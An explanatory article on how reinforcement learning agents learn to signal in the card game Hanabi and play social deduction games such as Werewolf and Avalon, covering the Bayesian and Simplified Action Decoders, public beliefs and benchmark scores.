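# How learning agents cooperate and deceive in games of hidden information: Hanabi and social deduction

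## What are Hanabi and social deduction games, and why are they hard for learning agents?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who can see each other's cards but not their own. It was designed by Antoine Bauza and won the Spiel des Jahres, a game-of-the-year award, in 2013. Social deduction games, such as Mafia (or Werewolf), Avalon and Among Us, divide players into two opposing teams, and only the smaller team knows who is on which side. In both kinds of game, players lack information that others have. Hanabi players try to share this information using very few hints, while in social deduction games one side also benefits from hiding or misrepresenting it. Researchers use both to test programs that learn by trial and error, because good play depends on what the other players know and how they will interpret a move.

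### The rules of Hanabi

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card it places, so the maximum score is 25. In the two-player game each player holds five cards, and the team starts with eight hint tokens and three lives.

On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses one token. The player names a colour or a rank that occurs in the partner's hand and points out every card that matches, so a partner who hears "your second and fourth cards are red" also learns that the other three are not. A player may discard only when the team has fewer than eight tokens. Discarding removes the card from the game and returns one token. A played card is added to its colour's stack if it comes next in that colour; otherwise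 the team loses the card and a life. After a discard or a play the player draws a replacement, and completing a stack also returns a token. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or when every player has taken one more turn after someone draws the last card.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed Hanabi as a benchmark for machine learning in *The Hanabi Challenge*. They calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints: eight from the opening tokens, up to 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. They say this is too few to tell players the colour and rank of all 25 cards the team needs. Discarding earns more hints but risks losing a needed card for good. If both green 2s are discarded, for instance, the green stack stops at 1 and the team loses four points. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep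 Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put the number of possible opening hands for two players at 6.2 × 10¹³.

Published Hanabi scores follow two conventions. Under the strict one, which follows the printed rules, a team that loses its third life scores 0. Under the lenient one, used in much of the research, the team keeps the points it had. Foerster and colleagues' agent averages 24.174 points under the lenient convention and 23.917 under the strict one. The choice reverses the ranking of two hand-written programs, FireFlower and SmartBot. FireFlower leads by 23.37 to 23.09 under the lenient convention and trails by 22.56 to 22.99 under the strict one. Its creator cared more about winning outright than about a high average, which probably explains why it runs out of lives more often. Bard and colleagues found that the convention matters most when partners do not know each other's habits,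 since teams lose lives when they misread hints.

### Social deduction games

*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the general form of social deduction games. Players are randomly split into two teams, and whatever one team gains, the other loses. Only the members of the smaller team learn who is on which side. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) describes the balance as one team having more players and the other having more information, and notes that such games generally alternate between a phase of action and a phase of voting. Players need to work out hidden roles from what others say, and to change how others vote by what they say themselves. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) treats these as two separate skills.

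In Werewolf, a minority of the players kills the others. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with seven players. Each night, two Werewolves choose a victim, a Seer checks whether one player is a Werewolf, and a Doctor picks one player to protect. Each day, the survivors discuss and vote someone out. The village wins when both Werewolves are gone, and the Werewolves win when they equal the remaining villagers in number. Even simple forms of the game lack a settled theory. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) calls the ideal strategies, leaving aside human psychology, a major open question.

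Avalon replaces killing with missions. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes a five-player game with three Resistance members and two Spies. Players take turns proposing a team of two or three, and everyone votes on it openly. The members of an approved team then secretly choose whether the mission succeeds, and a single Spy can make it fail. The Resistance wins after three successful missions, unless a Spy with the role of Assassin then correctly names Merlin. Merlin is the one Resistance member who knows every role from the start, and so has to help the team without seeming to know too much.

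Among Us is a video game in which crewmates move around a map and finish tasks while impostors kill them. Anyone who finds a body can report it, which starts a discussion and a vote. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) stress in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that claims in this game concern places and events that other players may have seen, whereas nobody can refute a claim made in Mafia. The difference is real but slightly overstated for versions of Mafia with a Seer, who learns hard facts.

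### Learning agents and what they observe

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Over many games, training shifts it towards actions that led to higher rewards. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed, and in recent work the policy is usually a neural network. For games with several players, researchers often use self-play, in which the agent trains with copies of itself or with partners that learn alongside it. They then report the agent's score with those same partners.

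Both kinds of game are partially observable, so each agent sees only part of the game's true state. The standard model for the cooperative case is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Each agent *a* has a history τᵃ of its own observations and actions, and picks an action uᵃ with probability πᵃ(uᵃ | τᵃ), where πᵃ is its policy. All agents receive the same reward, which in Hanabi is a point for each card the team plays successfully, and the goal is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward. Because the reward is shared, no player can gain at a teammate's expense. Researchers commonly let agents exchange information freely during training, but in actual play each agent must rely only on its own history.

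Social deduction games do not fit this model because the teams have opposing goals. Sarkar and colleagues use a broader model, the partially observable Markov game, in which each player has its own reward.

### Grounded information and convention

A player can learn more from a hint in Hanabi than it literally states. Bard and colleagues describe a position in which a player holds a red 1, which the team can play at once, and a yellow 1, which is useless because the team has already played one. A hint about 1s would mark both cards. Suppose the partner says "red" instead. From the rules alone, the player now knows that this card is red and that the others are not. This is the grounded information, and, as Foerster and colleagues observe, it would hold even if the partner chose hints at random.

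The player can also consider why the partner spent a scarce token on that card. The card is probably playable, and the choice of colour over rank may even suggest that another card in the hand is a 1 that the team cannot use. These conclusions depend on how the partner chooses hints and don't follow from the rules. A convention is a meaning that players attach to a move beyond its grounded information. People often arrive at such meanings without prior agreement, by assuming that the partner is trying to be useful. But a convention can also be arbitrary, as when a team decides that "red" means "play your newest card", whatever that card's colour. Even the absence of a hint can carry meaning. If a team always warns a player who is about to discard a precious card, a player who gets no warning can infer that the discard is safe.

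Hanabi players can communicate only through moves in the game. A hint uses up a token and a turn, and it has to be true. Discards and plays also convey information, but they change the cards on the table. Much of the earlier work on communication between learning agents gave them a separate channel for messages, so the training procedure could trace the listener's errors back through the channel and correct the speaker directly. Hanabi rules out this technique because it has no such channel. Social deduction games, as people play them, are full of what game theorists call cheap talk, which Hanabi lacks: messages that affect the game only by changing what others believe. Players accuse, defend themselves and dispute each other's claims, and a false statement has no penalty until someone sees through it.

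### Why signalling is hard to learn

A signal helps only if the partner can interpret it. Under the arbitrary convention above, "red" tells the partner that its newest card is playable. If an agent starts using this convention while its partner still takes hints literally, it uses up a hint token for little benefit. If the partner starts playing its newest card on hearing "red" while the hint still means only red, it will lose lives. The agents would do much better if they both changed, but neither change helps on its own. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In the extreme case, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, players neither try to inform each other nor listen, because doing one is useless without the other. Bard and colleagues give this as an example of the inferior equilibria where learning agents can get stuck. When they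 trained one type of agent on the two-player game in 50 independent runs, about a third of the runs stayed below 15 points and appeared to have stopped improving.

Exploration makes matters worse. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions that do not look best, and a common method, ε-greedy exploration, has it take a random action with probability ε and its preferred action otherwise. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write out what this does to an observer. Let B(h) be the probability that the observer gives to a possible history h of the game, and let |U| be the number of actions available. After the observer sees the partner take action u, Bayes' rule gives

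P(h | u) ∝ [(1 − ε) · 1(u is the preferred action in h) + ε/|U|] · B(h)

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Without exploration only the first term remains, and it strikes out every history in which the partner would have done something else. The second term lets all of them back in. Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose there are 20 actions, as in two-player Hanabi, and the partner prefers a certain hint in just one situation, which had a probability of 5 per cent beforehand. With ε = 0 the hint makes the observer certain of that situation. With ε = 0.2 the probability is 81 per cent, with ε = 0.5 it is 52.5 per cent, and with ε = 1 the hint is pure noise and the figure stays at 5.

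Bard and colleagues dealt with this in one of their agents by reducing ε to zero within the first 1,000 training steps, which keeps the signals clear but leaves the agent little chance to discover new ones. They also identify a problem that less noise would not solve, which is that a hint's meaning depends on all the other situations in which the same player would have given it. An agent that tries a new hint on a single turn tests it on a partner who still reads it the old way, so the trial can make a good convention look bad.

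Players must also reason about beliefs about beliefs. To interpret a hint, a player has to consider what the partner could see and what the partner thought the player already knew. The partner, in choosing the hint, had to consider how the player would interpret it. Experienced players take this reasoning several steps further. In a move called the finesse, which needs at least three players, Player 0 tells Player 2 that a certain card is a 2. Player 2 concludes that it must be the white 2, which the team can play, but it is the red 2, and the red stack is still empty. Player 1, whose turn comes in between, sees the red 2, foresees the mistake, and asks why Player 0 would have invited it. The sensible explanation is that Player 1 holds the red 1 and should play it now, probably from the newest position in the hand. Player 1 does so, Player 2's mistaken play succeeds, and the team has placed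 two cards for one token by giving a teammate a false belief.

Reasoning about other players' beliefs can continue indefinitely, because players can form beliefs about any belief. Foerster and colleagues note that models which represent the whole hierarchy are often impossible to compute in practice. They instead use a public belief, which is the probability of each possible set of private facts given only what all players have seen. Every player can calculate this belief and get the same result.

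Carminati and colleagues regard communication as the main challenge of hidden-role games, because members of the majority want to inform their teammates but not their opponents, and cannot tell the two apart. In Avalon, for example, a clear signal from Merlin may inform the Assassin as easily as the Resistance. A Hanabi player can at least assume that the partner wants to understand and be understood.

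### Hanabi as a benchmark

Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a challenge for learning agents in 2019 because the games in which programs had recently overtaken people did not pose these problems. Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, a program that plays its part of any equilibrium is guaranteed at least that equilibrium's expected result, whatever its opponent does. Hanabi has no such guarantee, because a policy that does very well with one partner may fail badly with another who hints differently.

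They also observe that beginners point out playable cards in their first game and confidently play cards they can only partly identify. They take this as a sign of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. The observation is plausible, but they admit that it is hard to quantify, and they did not measure human players. They compared the learning agents with hand-written programs instead, partly because people playing online often abandon a game once a perfect score is no longer possible, which would bias the data.

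The paper sets two tasks. In self-play, the training procedure controls every player and is designed to maximize the average score, either within 100 million turns of experience or with no limit. In ad-hoc team play, an agent joins partners it has never played with, drawn from a pool with varied strategies. It first receives a record of ten games those partners played among themselves, then plays one game with them. Its memory is wiped before the next trial.

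Some of the paper's own comparisons show that the self-play task is a weaker test of theory of mind than the proposal suggests. One hand-written program, HatBot, uses hints as a code. The player giving the hint works out a recommended action for each of the other players, turns the recommendations into numbers, adds them up, and uses the remainder after division to choose the hint. Every other player sees all the hands but their own, so each can work out what the rest were told and recover the missing number. A related program, WTFWThat, uses the same method to convey facts about the cards and averages 24.89 points with five players, while the best learning agent in the paper reached 16.80 after 20 billion steps of training. WTFWThat does this without reasoning about anyone's intentions, using only a code that all five players share in advance. Players in ad-hoc play have no such shared code,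 and when Bard and colleagues paired their separately trained agents, many of the teams scored close to zero.

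## How does the Bayesian action decoder teach players to signal through their moves?

The hat-code programs do well at Hanabi because a person gave all the players the same code before the game. The Bayesian action decoder, or BAD, lets agents learn their own code. Foerster and colleagues released it in 2018 and published it in 2019, and it held the two-player record for about a year. On every turn, BAD makes public the rule that the acting player uses to choose a move, even while the agents are still experimenting. A listener can therefore read a new signal correctly the first time a speaker tries it, which ordinary learning agents cannot do.

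### A coordinator that sees only public facts

The method begins with the public belief, which every player can compute:

Bₜ = P(private facts at turn t | public facts up to turn t)

In Hanabi, the private facts are the cards in both hands, since neither player can see its own hand. The public facts include the hints so far, the stacks, the discards and the remaining tokens and lives.

A player who acted on this belief alone would ignore the cards it can see. BAD avoids this with an idea from control theory. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, studied teams of controllers that take their own measurements and share only some of them. They imagined a coordinator who knows only the shared information. The coordinator cannot tell a controller which action to take, because it does not know what the controller has measured,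 but it can give the controller a list with one action for each possible measurement. Nayyar and colleagues call this list a prescription, and Foerster and colleagues call it a partial policy.

The players do not need a real coordinator for this. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021) point out in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* that each player can run an identical copy of it. The copies all receive the same public information, so they produce the same list.

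Nayyar and colleagues proved that a team can do just as well this way, since any set of individual strategies has a matching coordinator strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa. The coordinator can also have fewer options to compare. In their example, two controllers both see a shared signal, and each also sees a private one before choosing between two actions. Every signal has two possible values. An individual strategy must name an action for each of four signal combinations, so each controller has 16 strategies and the pair has 256. The coordinator can handle each value of the shared signal separately. For each value, a controller has four ways to assign actions to its private signal, so the coordinator compares 16 pairs per value, or 32 in all.

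The coordinator can also change the whole team's behaviour at once. Controllers who instead improve their strategies one at a time, with the others held fixed, stop when no single change helps, even if a joint change would. *Decentralized stochastic control*, a 2013 overview, credits the general approach to Nayyar and colleagues and lists earlier versions for special cases, such as controllers who learn each other's data after a delay.

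BAD applies the idea to each turn of a game as follows:

1. Every player computes the public belief B.
2. The coordinator, a neural network that every player runs, takes in B and the other public facts and chooses a partial policy π̂ for the player whose turn it is.
3. That player looks up its private observation fᵃ in the table and takes the action u = π̂(fᵃ).
4. Everyone sees u and uses it, together with π̂, to update B.

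### What a move reveals

The update in the last step is Bayes' rule. Leaving out the public facts, on which every term depends, it is

P(fᵃ | u, B, π̂) ∝ 1(π̂(fᵃ) = u) · B(fᵃ)

where 1(·) has the same meaning as before. The players go through every private observation that the acting player might have had. They strike out those for which the table lists a different action, then rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. In Hanabi, the acting player's private observation is its partner's hand. The update therefore narrows down exactly the cards that the partner cannot see.

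The formula resembles the one for watching a partner who explores at random, but it has no term for random actions. BAD's agents explore through the coordinator's random choice of table. Everyone knows which table was chosen, and the table then fixes the action. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a way to resolve the conflict between exploration and communication.

The table's entries for other hands matter as much as the entry the player used. Suppose a player hints "red". If the table lists that hint for every hand with a red card in it, the partner learns only the grounded information. If the table lists it only for hands whose newest card is playable, the partner also learns that its newest card is playable. The player makes the same move in both cases, so the difference in what the partner learns comes entirely from the actions the player would have taken had it seen a different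 hand. Foerster and colleagues call these counterfactual actions.

This also explains how BAD escapes the trap in which speaker and listener each wait for the other to change. When the coordinator tries a table containing a new signal, the listener's belief immediately reflects that signal, because the update uses the new table. The listener may still have to learn how to act on that belief, but it does not have to learn the signal separately.

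Foerster and colleagues relate the update to theory of mind, since people also interpret an action by considering why someone would have chosen it. The comparison suits the filtering step, but a BAD player doesn't have to work out how its partner thinks, as a person would, because it has an exact copy of its partner's decision rule.

### A game with two cards and three actions

BAD was first tested on a game small enough to work through by hand. Each of two players receives card 1 or card 2 with equal probability and sees only its own. Player 1 chooses action A, B or C, and Player 2 sees that choice and then chooses a, b or c. The team then scores the points below, which Sokota and colleagues list for the same game in a later set of test problems.

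| Player 1's card and action | Player 2 has card 1: a | b | c | Player 2 has card 2: a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card 1, A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Card 1, B | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Card 1, C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Card 2, A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Card 2, B | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Card 2, C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The team can score 8 every time without signalling if Player 1 always chooses B and Player 2 always answers b, whatever their cards. To score 10 every time, the team needs Player 2 to know Player 1's card. Player 1 can reveal it by choosing C with card 1 and A with card 2. Player 2 then answers C with a if it holds card 1 and c if it holds card 2, and answers A with c if it holds card 1 and a if it holds card 2.

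Before the first move, the public belief gives each of Player 1's two possible cards a probability of ½. Suppose the coordinator picks the signalling table, which lists C for card 1 and A for card 2, and Player 1 chooses C. Card 1 gets a weight of 1 × ½ and card 2 gets 0 × ½. After rescaling, card 1 has a probability of 1, so Player 2 can be sure of scoring 10. If the coordinator instead picks the table that lists B for both cards, each card has a weight of ½ after Player 1 chooses B, so the probabilities stay at ½.

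A third table, with A for both cards, would force Player 2 to guess. The belief again stays at one half, and either of the two sensible answers has an expected score of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Action A thus reveals card 2 under the signalling table but nothing under this one.

The team can also get stuck at an average of 9. If Player 1 chooses A with card 1 and B with card 2, Player 2 always knows which card Player 1 holds, and the team averages 9. To reach 10, the coordinator has to change both entries. Changing only the entry for card 1, from A to C, leaves the average at 9, and changing only the entry for card 2, from B to A, cuts it to 5 because Player 2 can no longer tell the cards apart.

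In this game, BAD clearly beat an ordinary policy-gradient learner, which makes actions more likely when good rewards follow them. Foerster and colleagues also tried a version that reinforces the entire table, including the entries the player did not use, but it added little. However, Hu and Foerster report that BAD averaged around 9.5 in this game and that a simple learner with no public belief did about as well. An average of 9.5 would fit a mixture of runs that reached 10 and runs that stuck at 9.

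### Scaling up to Hanabi

BAD has to approximate because the full calculation is infeasible in Hanabi. At the start of a two-player game, the acting player might see any of about nine million hands, counting the order of the cards, and it has up to 20 actions. The number of possible tables is therefore roughly 20 to the power of nine million. The belief is also too large to handle, since it would have to cover 6.2 × 10¹³ deals. Poker programs such as DeepStack and Libratus also used beliefs of this kind, but they could update them exactly because they could list all the possibilities.

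The program uses a network to compute entries of the table as needed, and never writes the table out. The network takes in the public belief, the other public facts and one private observation, and returns a probability for each action. It treats the entries for different observations as independent draws, so the work grows in proportion to the number of observations instead of exponentially. Before the game, the players also share a random seed that fixes how each draw comes out, so any player can compute any entry and get the same result as the others. Foerster and colleagues compare this to the shared ways of reasoning that people bring to card games, though the comparison is loose because people do not share a random seed.

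BAD keeps a separate set of probabilities over the 25 kinds of card for each of the ten card positions. This factorised belief needs about 250 numbers instead of trillions, but it can't represent how one card depends on another. If a hint means that either the second or the third card is playable, but not both, a factorised belief can only show that each is somewhat more likely to be playable.

To read a move, the players draw a sample of possible hands from the current belief. They run the network on each one to see whether it would have led to the action they observed. For each position and each kind of card, they then update a running likelihood L:

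new L = old L × (sampled hands with that card there that lead to the observed action) / (sampled hands with that card there)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a player hints "red". Of the 300 sampled hands with a red 1 in the newest position, 240 would have led to that hint, compared with six of the 120 with a red 4 there. The players therefore multiply the likelihood of the red 1 by 0.8 and that of the red 4 by 0.05, which raises the odds of a red 1 over a red 4 by a factor of 16.

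Foerster and colleagues used 3,000 sampled hands for each update in training and 20,000 in the final test. Because the belief treats cards separately, some sampled hands are impossible, such as one with two red 5s. The program therefore drew five times as many hands as it needed and kept the first 3,000 legal ones.

The paper compares three versions of the belief. V0, the simplest, handles each card position separately. It weights each possible card by the number of copies that players have not yet played or discarded, and gives zero weight to cards that the hints rule out for that position. V0 misses some obvious deductions. For example, there is only one green 5, but even after hints have shown that a player holds it, V0 may still allow a card drawn later to be the green 5.

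V1 corrects this by subtracting the copies that are probably in other positions:

B(card in position i) ∝ (copies left − expected copies in all other positions) × (1 if the hints allow it, otherwise 0)

Each position's probabilities depend on those of the others, so the program repeats the calculation, 100 times in training. The result, V1, still contains only grounded information and card counting.

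V2 adds what the players' choices reveal. It multiplies the V1 formula by the likelihood L and repeats the calculation in the same way. For stability, the final belief is 99 per cent this result and 1 per cent V1. The mixture also leaves a small probability on a card that sampling error has wrongly ruled out, so later evidence can restore it.

### Results in Hanabi

Foerster and colleagues compared BAD with two hand-written programs and two learning agents based on LSTMs, neural networks that carry memory from turn to turn. One LSTM agent received the V0 belief and the other received V1. Both had to learn the further meaning of moves without explicit calculation. BAD's network has no memory because the V2 belief sums up the past. The scores below use the lenient convention.

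| Agent | Training steps | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-written) | none | 23.09 | 29.5% |
| FireFlower (hand-written) | none | 23.37 | 52.6% |
| LSTM with V0 | 20.2 billion | 23.622 | 36.5% |
| LSTM with V1 | 21.1 billion | 23.919 | 47.5% |
| BAD | 16.3 billion | 24.174 | 58.6% |

The three learning agents each played 100,000 test games, and FireFlower's figures come from 25,000. BAD's 24.174 was the best known two-player result at the time. Under the strict convention, the same agent averaged 23.917, also a record, although it had not trained under that rule. Hu and Foerster's simpler method beat the strict-convention score in 2019.

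The paper reports that BAD scored about nine points higher than earlier published learning agents, but the LSTM agent with the V0 belief had already closed most of that gap without any of the mechanisms specific to BAD. Moving from V0 to V1, which only improves the card counting, added 0.30 points. Moving from V1 to BAD, which adds explicit reasoning about choices, added 0.26. These small gains still matter this close to the maximum of 25, and each step raised the share of perfect games by about 11 percentage points.

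The reported scores also depend on how the agents were selected. Each training run used a population of 30 agents. Periodically, weaker agents copied the networks and settings of agents that scored at least half a point higher, with small random changes to the settings. The authors then tested every agent on 10,000 games and ran the best one on a final 100,000. Because the final games were new, lucky deals during selection do not inflate the final score, but it still describes only the best agent in the population. The reported standard error, 0.004 points for BAD, reflects luck in the deal and does not show how much scores might vary between training runs.

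### What the hints came to mean

When a BAD agent hints "red" or "yellow", it usually means that the partner's newest card is playable, whatever its colour. The partner played that card next in more than 80 per cent of cases. The signal is useful because players usually know least about the card they have just drawn, and one hint token is enough to get it played. All the best agents that Foerster and colleagues studied used two colours for this purpose.

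The 80 per cent figure is suggestive, but the agents mostly play and discard their newest card anyway, so some of those plays would have happened without the hint. The evidence for a second pattern is weaker. After a hint of "white" or "blue", the partner discarded its newest card in just over 25 per cent of cases.

David Wu, the creator of FireFlower, provides stronger evidence. He reviewed some of the games, checking the agents' beliefs as well as their moves, and the paper includes his comments, which it describes as anecdotal. Wu confirmed the red and yellow convention and found that when the hint also touched other cards, it often meant that those were playable too, usually in order from newest to oldest. The agents also used hints to point directly at a playable card, as people do, and in that case the order tended to be oldest to newest.

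Wu also found a system for protecting valuable cards. The agents discarded their newest card by default, so a partner who saw a 5 or the last copy of a needed card there had to warn them. A "green" hint that did not touch the newest card seemed to serve as one such warning. The agents gave these warnings so reliably that the partner could infer from almost any other action that its newest card was safe to lose. The agents did not make this inference when the partner had another card that both players knew was useless, since the partner would discard that one first. The absence of a warning is informative only if both players know when one would have been given. BAD's update needs no special rule for this, because the table for the turn lists a warning for the dangerous hands, so a different action rules those hands out.

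Some of the agents' inferences were unlike anything a person would make. In one game, a player's discard implied that a certain card in its partner's hand was almost certainly red, though this was of no immediate use. Wu thought such cases were rarer than one might expect. The method allows a code that changes completely every third turn, but most of the hints he looked at made sense to him. He called the play "really quite beautiful" and judged the conventions much more efficient than natural human ones in the early game.

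Wu was less impressed by the endgame. In one game the players knew, or could infer, every playable card they held and only had to play them and wait for the rest. One player wasted a turn on a hint that made its partner's belief about a card less accurate, and the partner then discarded a useful 4. Wu suggested that the players had not fully learned this part of the game because a late mistake usually loses only a small fraction of a point. BAD does not look ahead during play, so it cannot catch such errors before making them.

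### How much the conventions conveyed

V0, V1 and V2 can all describe the same position, so Foerster and colleagues could measure what the conventions added. While BAD played, they recorded how much probability each belief gave to each card's true identity. They scored the beliefs by cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over cards. The score is zero when a belief is certain and correct, and it rises steeply when a belief is confident and wrong. V1 improved somewhat on V0, and V2 improved much more. They report that the Bayesian update reduced uncertainty about the hands by around 40 per cent compared with beliefs based on grounded information alone.

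They also write that roughly 40 per cent of the information came through conventions, which is a different quantity. A card drawn from a full deck carries about 4.6 bits of uncertainty. Suppose, for illustration, that hints and card counting reduce this to 2 bits and conventions reduce it further to 1.2. Conventions have then removed 40 per cent of the remaining uncertainty, but they supplied only 0.8 of the 3.4 bits the player learned, or about a quarter. The first wording, which refers to remaining uncertainty, is safer and appears in both the paper's introduction and its conclusion.

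On either reading, the agents communicated a good deal of information beyond what the rules of the game provide. Their conventions must have been mostly accurate, because confident but false conclusions from each other's moves would have raised the cross-entropy. The measurement does not show how much of this information came from an arbitrary code, because V2 includes everything that follows from knowing the partner's policy. That includes both the sensible assumption that a hinted card is useful and the purely conventional meaning of "yellow".

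The gain is also limited to players who know that policy. An observer who knew the rules of Hanabi but not BAD's network would have only V1. A partner that followed a different policy would cause a worse problem, because the update could then rule out the true hand.

### Limits of the method

Foerster and colleagues tested BAD only on two-player Hanabi and left larger teams to future work. They also built in much of what the agent needed to know about the game, including the make-up of the deck, the consequences of every hint and a way of recognising impossible hands. The formula for V1, too, is specific to counting cards. Hu and Foerster object to this reliance on expert knowledge and to the extra computation that sampling requires. They also note that the type of training BAD used tends to get stuck at inferior solutions, which they think is why it needed a population of agents and therefore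 still more games.

Sokota and colleagues raise the more basic objection that BAD's approximations prevent it from solving games small enough to solve by trying every policy, such as the two-card game. The belief in that game is exact, so the problem is probably how BAD searches for tables. It adjusts the entries for different observations as independent draws, and this kind of gradual improvement guarantees only a solution that no small change can improve. Such a search can stall at a solution like the 9-point trap.

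The coordinator itself does not seem to be at fault. Sokota and colleagues tested six tiny games, including this one, and gave a simple learning method the exact public belief and complete tables to choose from. It solved all six, while the best of five methods without a coordinator solved four. They then built CAPI, a program that keeps the coordinator but searches more thoroughly. On each turn, it scores up to 10,000 complete sets of instructions by their expected immediate reward plus the estimated value of the beliefs they would lead to, and trains its network towards the best.

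One test of CAPI was a trading game in which each of two players receives one of 12 items and can send one of 12 signals. Each player then privately requests one of 144 trades, and they score only if both requests match the two items. CAPI found a perfect solution in 30 of 32 runs, and the five other methods never found one. But CAPI has to store a separate entry for every private observation a player might have, which makes it unusable for a game as large as Hanabi.

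## Can agents learn to signal without computing beliefs explicitly?

BAD keeps new signals readable during training, but it relies on a public belief programmed specially for Hanabi. Later in 2019, Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) made signals about as readable with a much simpler method. Agents still explore at random, but the training program also gives each agent the actions its teammates would have preferred. A neural network with memory then learns what those preferences imply about the cards. Researchers have since used explicit beliefs for a different purpose, to help trained agents choose better moves during a game.

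### Exploration without the blur

A two-card example shows both the problem that exploration causes and SAD's remedy. A player holds card 1 or card 2 with equal probability and has three actions. It prefers action A with card 1 and action B with card 2, but with probability 0.3 it picks one of the three actions at random. Its teammate sees A. With card 1, the probability of A is 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8, and with card 2 it is 0.3/3 = 0.1. By Bayes' rule,

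P(card 1 | A) = (0.8 × ½) / (0.8 × ½ + 0.1 × ½) = 8/9

Without exploration the teammate would be certain, and with only random actions the teammate's belief would stay at one half. Hu and Foerster describe this effect of exploration as blurring. One blurred move does little harm, but a Hanabi player must interpret dozens of moves, and each error carries over into the next belief.

SAD keeps exploration from obscuring what an action reveals by having the acting agent choose two actions on every training turn. The game executes the exploratory one, which may be random. The other, u*, is the action the agent currently rates highest. It doesn't affect the game, but teammates receive it as an extra input on the next turn. An observer who sees u* can drop the term for random actions from Bayes' rule and keep only the histories in which the agent would have preferred that action. In the example,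 a player with card 1 might happen to take action C, but its teammate would still see that it preferred A and could be certain of the card. Exploration stops after training, so agents always take their preferred action. Teammates can then use the observed move as the extra input, and no information passes outside the game.

SAD never calculates this update, which only describes what an ideal observer could infer. Its network has to learn a substitute from experience, and Hu and Foerster doubt that it recovers the exact beliefs. The agent's input does include V0, the simple card-counting belief from the work on BAD, so SAD leaves out only the explicit reasoning about why a teammate chose a move, which depends on conventions.

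### The learning method

SAD uses Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the total future reward, Q, from taking each action and playing as well as it can afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards the reward the agent has just received plus its estimate for the best next action. Hu and Foerster used a recurrent network, an LSTM, so the estimates could depend on the whole game so far. They ran 6,400 games at a time on one machine with two graphics processors.

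In the simplest version, independent Q-learning, each agent treats its teammates as part of the environment. The agent assumes that its own next action will be the best one, but makes no such correction for its teammates. Their random blunders therefore lower its estimates for perfectly good moves. A value decomposition network, or VDN, instead estimates one value for the team as a sum:

Q(team) = Q¹(τ¹, u¹) + Q²(τ², u²) + …

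Each term in the sum depends on only one agent's history and action, so the agents can maximise the sum during play by each maximising its own term, without exchanging information. In training, the program fits the sum to the team's reward, assuming that everyone will act well from the next turn on. SAD adds the preferred-action input to this method.

Hu and Foerster also tried an auxiliary task, in which the network predicts whether each card in the agent's own hand is playable, discardable or of unknown status. The training program has access to the cards and adds the prediction error to the quantity that training reduces. This encourages the network to extract information from hints, but the agent doesn't use the predictions to choose its moves.

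### What the extra input achieved

In the two-card game, adding the preferred action raised a simple learner's average from about 9.5 to 9.97 out of 10. For Hanabi, Hu and Foerster trained each method 13 times for each team size and tested every final agent on 100,000 games under the strict convention. The best of the 13 runs scored as follows:

| Method | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
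|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.97 | 23.69 | 22.76 | 21.29 |
| VDN | 23.96 | 23.99 | 23.79 | 21.80 |
| SAD | 24.01 | 23.93 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.08 | 23.81 | 23.47 | 22.25 |

The top score in each column was a record for learning agents, and 24.08 was the best two-player result by any method. SAD itself gave a large benefit only with five players, where it averaged 22.06 over all 13 runs and VDN averaged 21.18, with standard errors of 0.23 and 0.12. SAD averaged 23.87 to VDN's 23.83 with two players, and 23.27 to 23.03 with four, but chance could easily produce those differences. With three players, plain VDN had the best single run, but the two methods tied on average.

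The blur from random moves may have done little harm in small teams because no agent in these runs acted at random more than 10 per cent of the time. With five players, an agent has to interpret four teammates' moves between its own turns, so small errors have more chances to add up.

The auxiliary task helped with two players but lowered the average score by 0.13 points with three, 0.49 with four and 0.59 with five. In the five-player game, runs with the task varied less and sometimes scored higher during training than runs without it, but they finished with lower scores. Hu and Foerster did not determine why.

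### Whether agents need explicit beliefs

The best VDN and independent agents slightly exceeded BAD's average of 23.917 under the strict convention, with neither a public belief nor SAD's extra input. The comparison is not quite fair, since BAD had trained under the lenient convention and had no reason to protect its last life. BAD still played more perfect games than the best SAD agent, 58.6 per cent against 56.1. It is unclear how much the mismatch hurt BAD. In *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019) trained one agent under the lenient rule and tested it under the strict one to keep it from becoming overly cautious.

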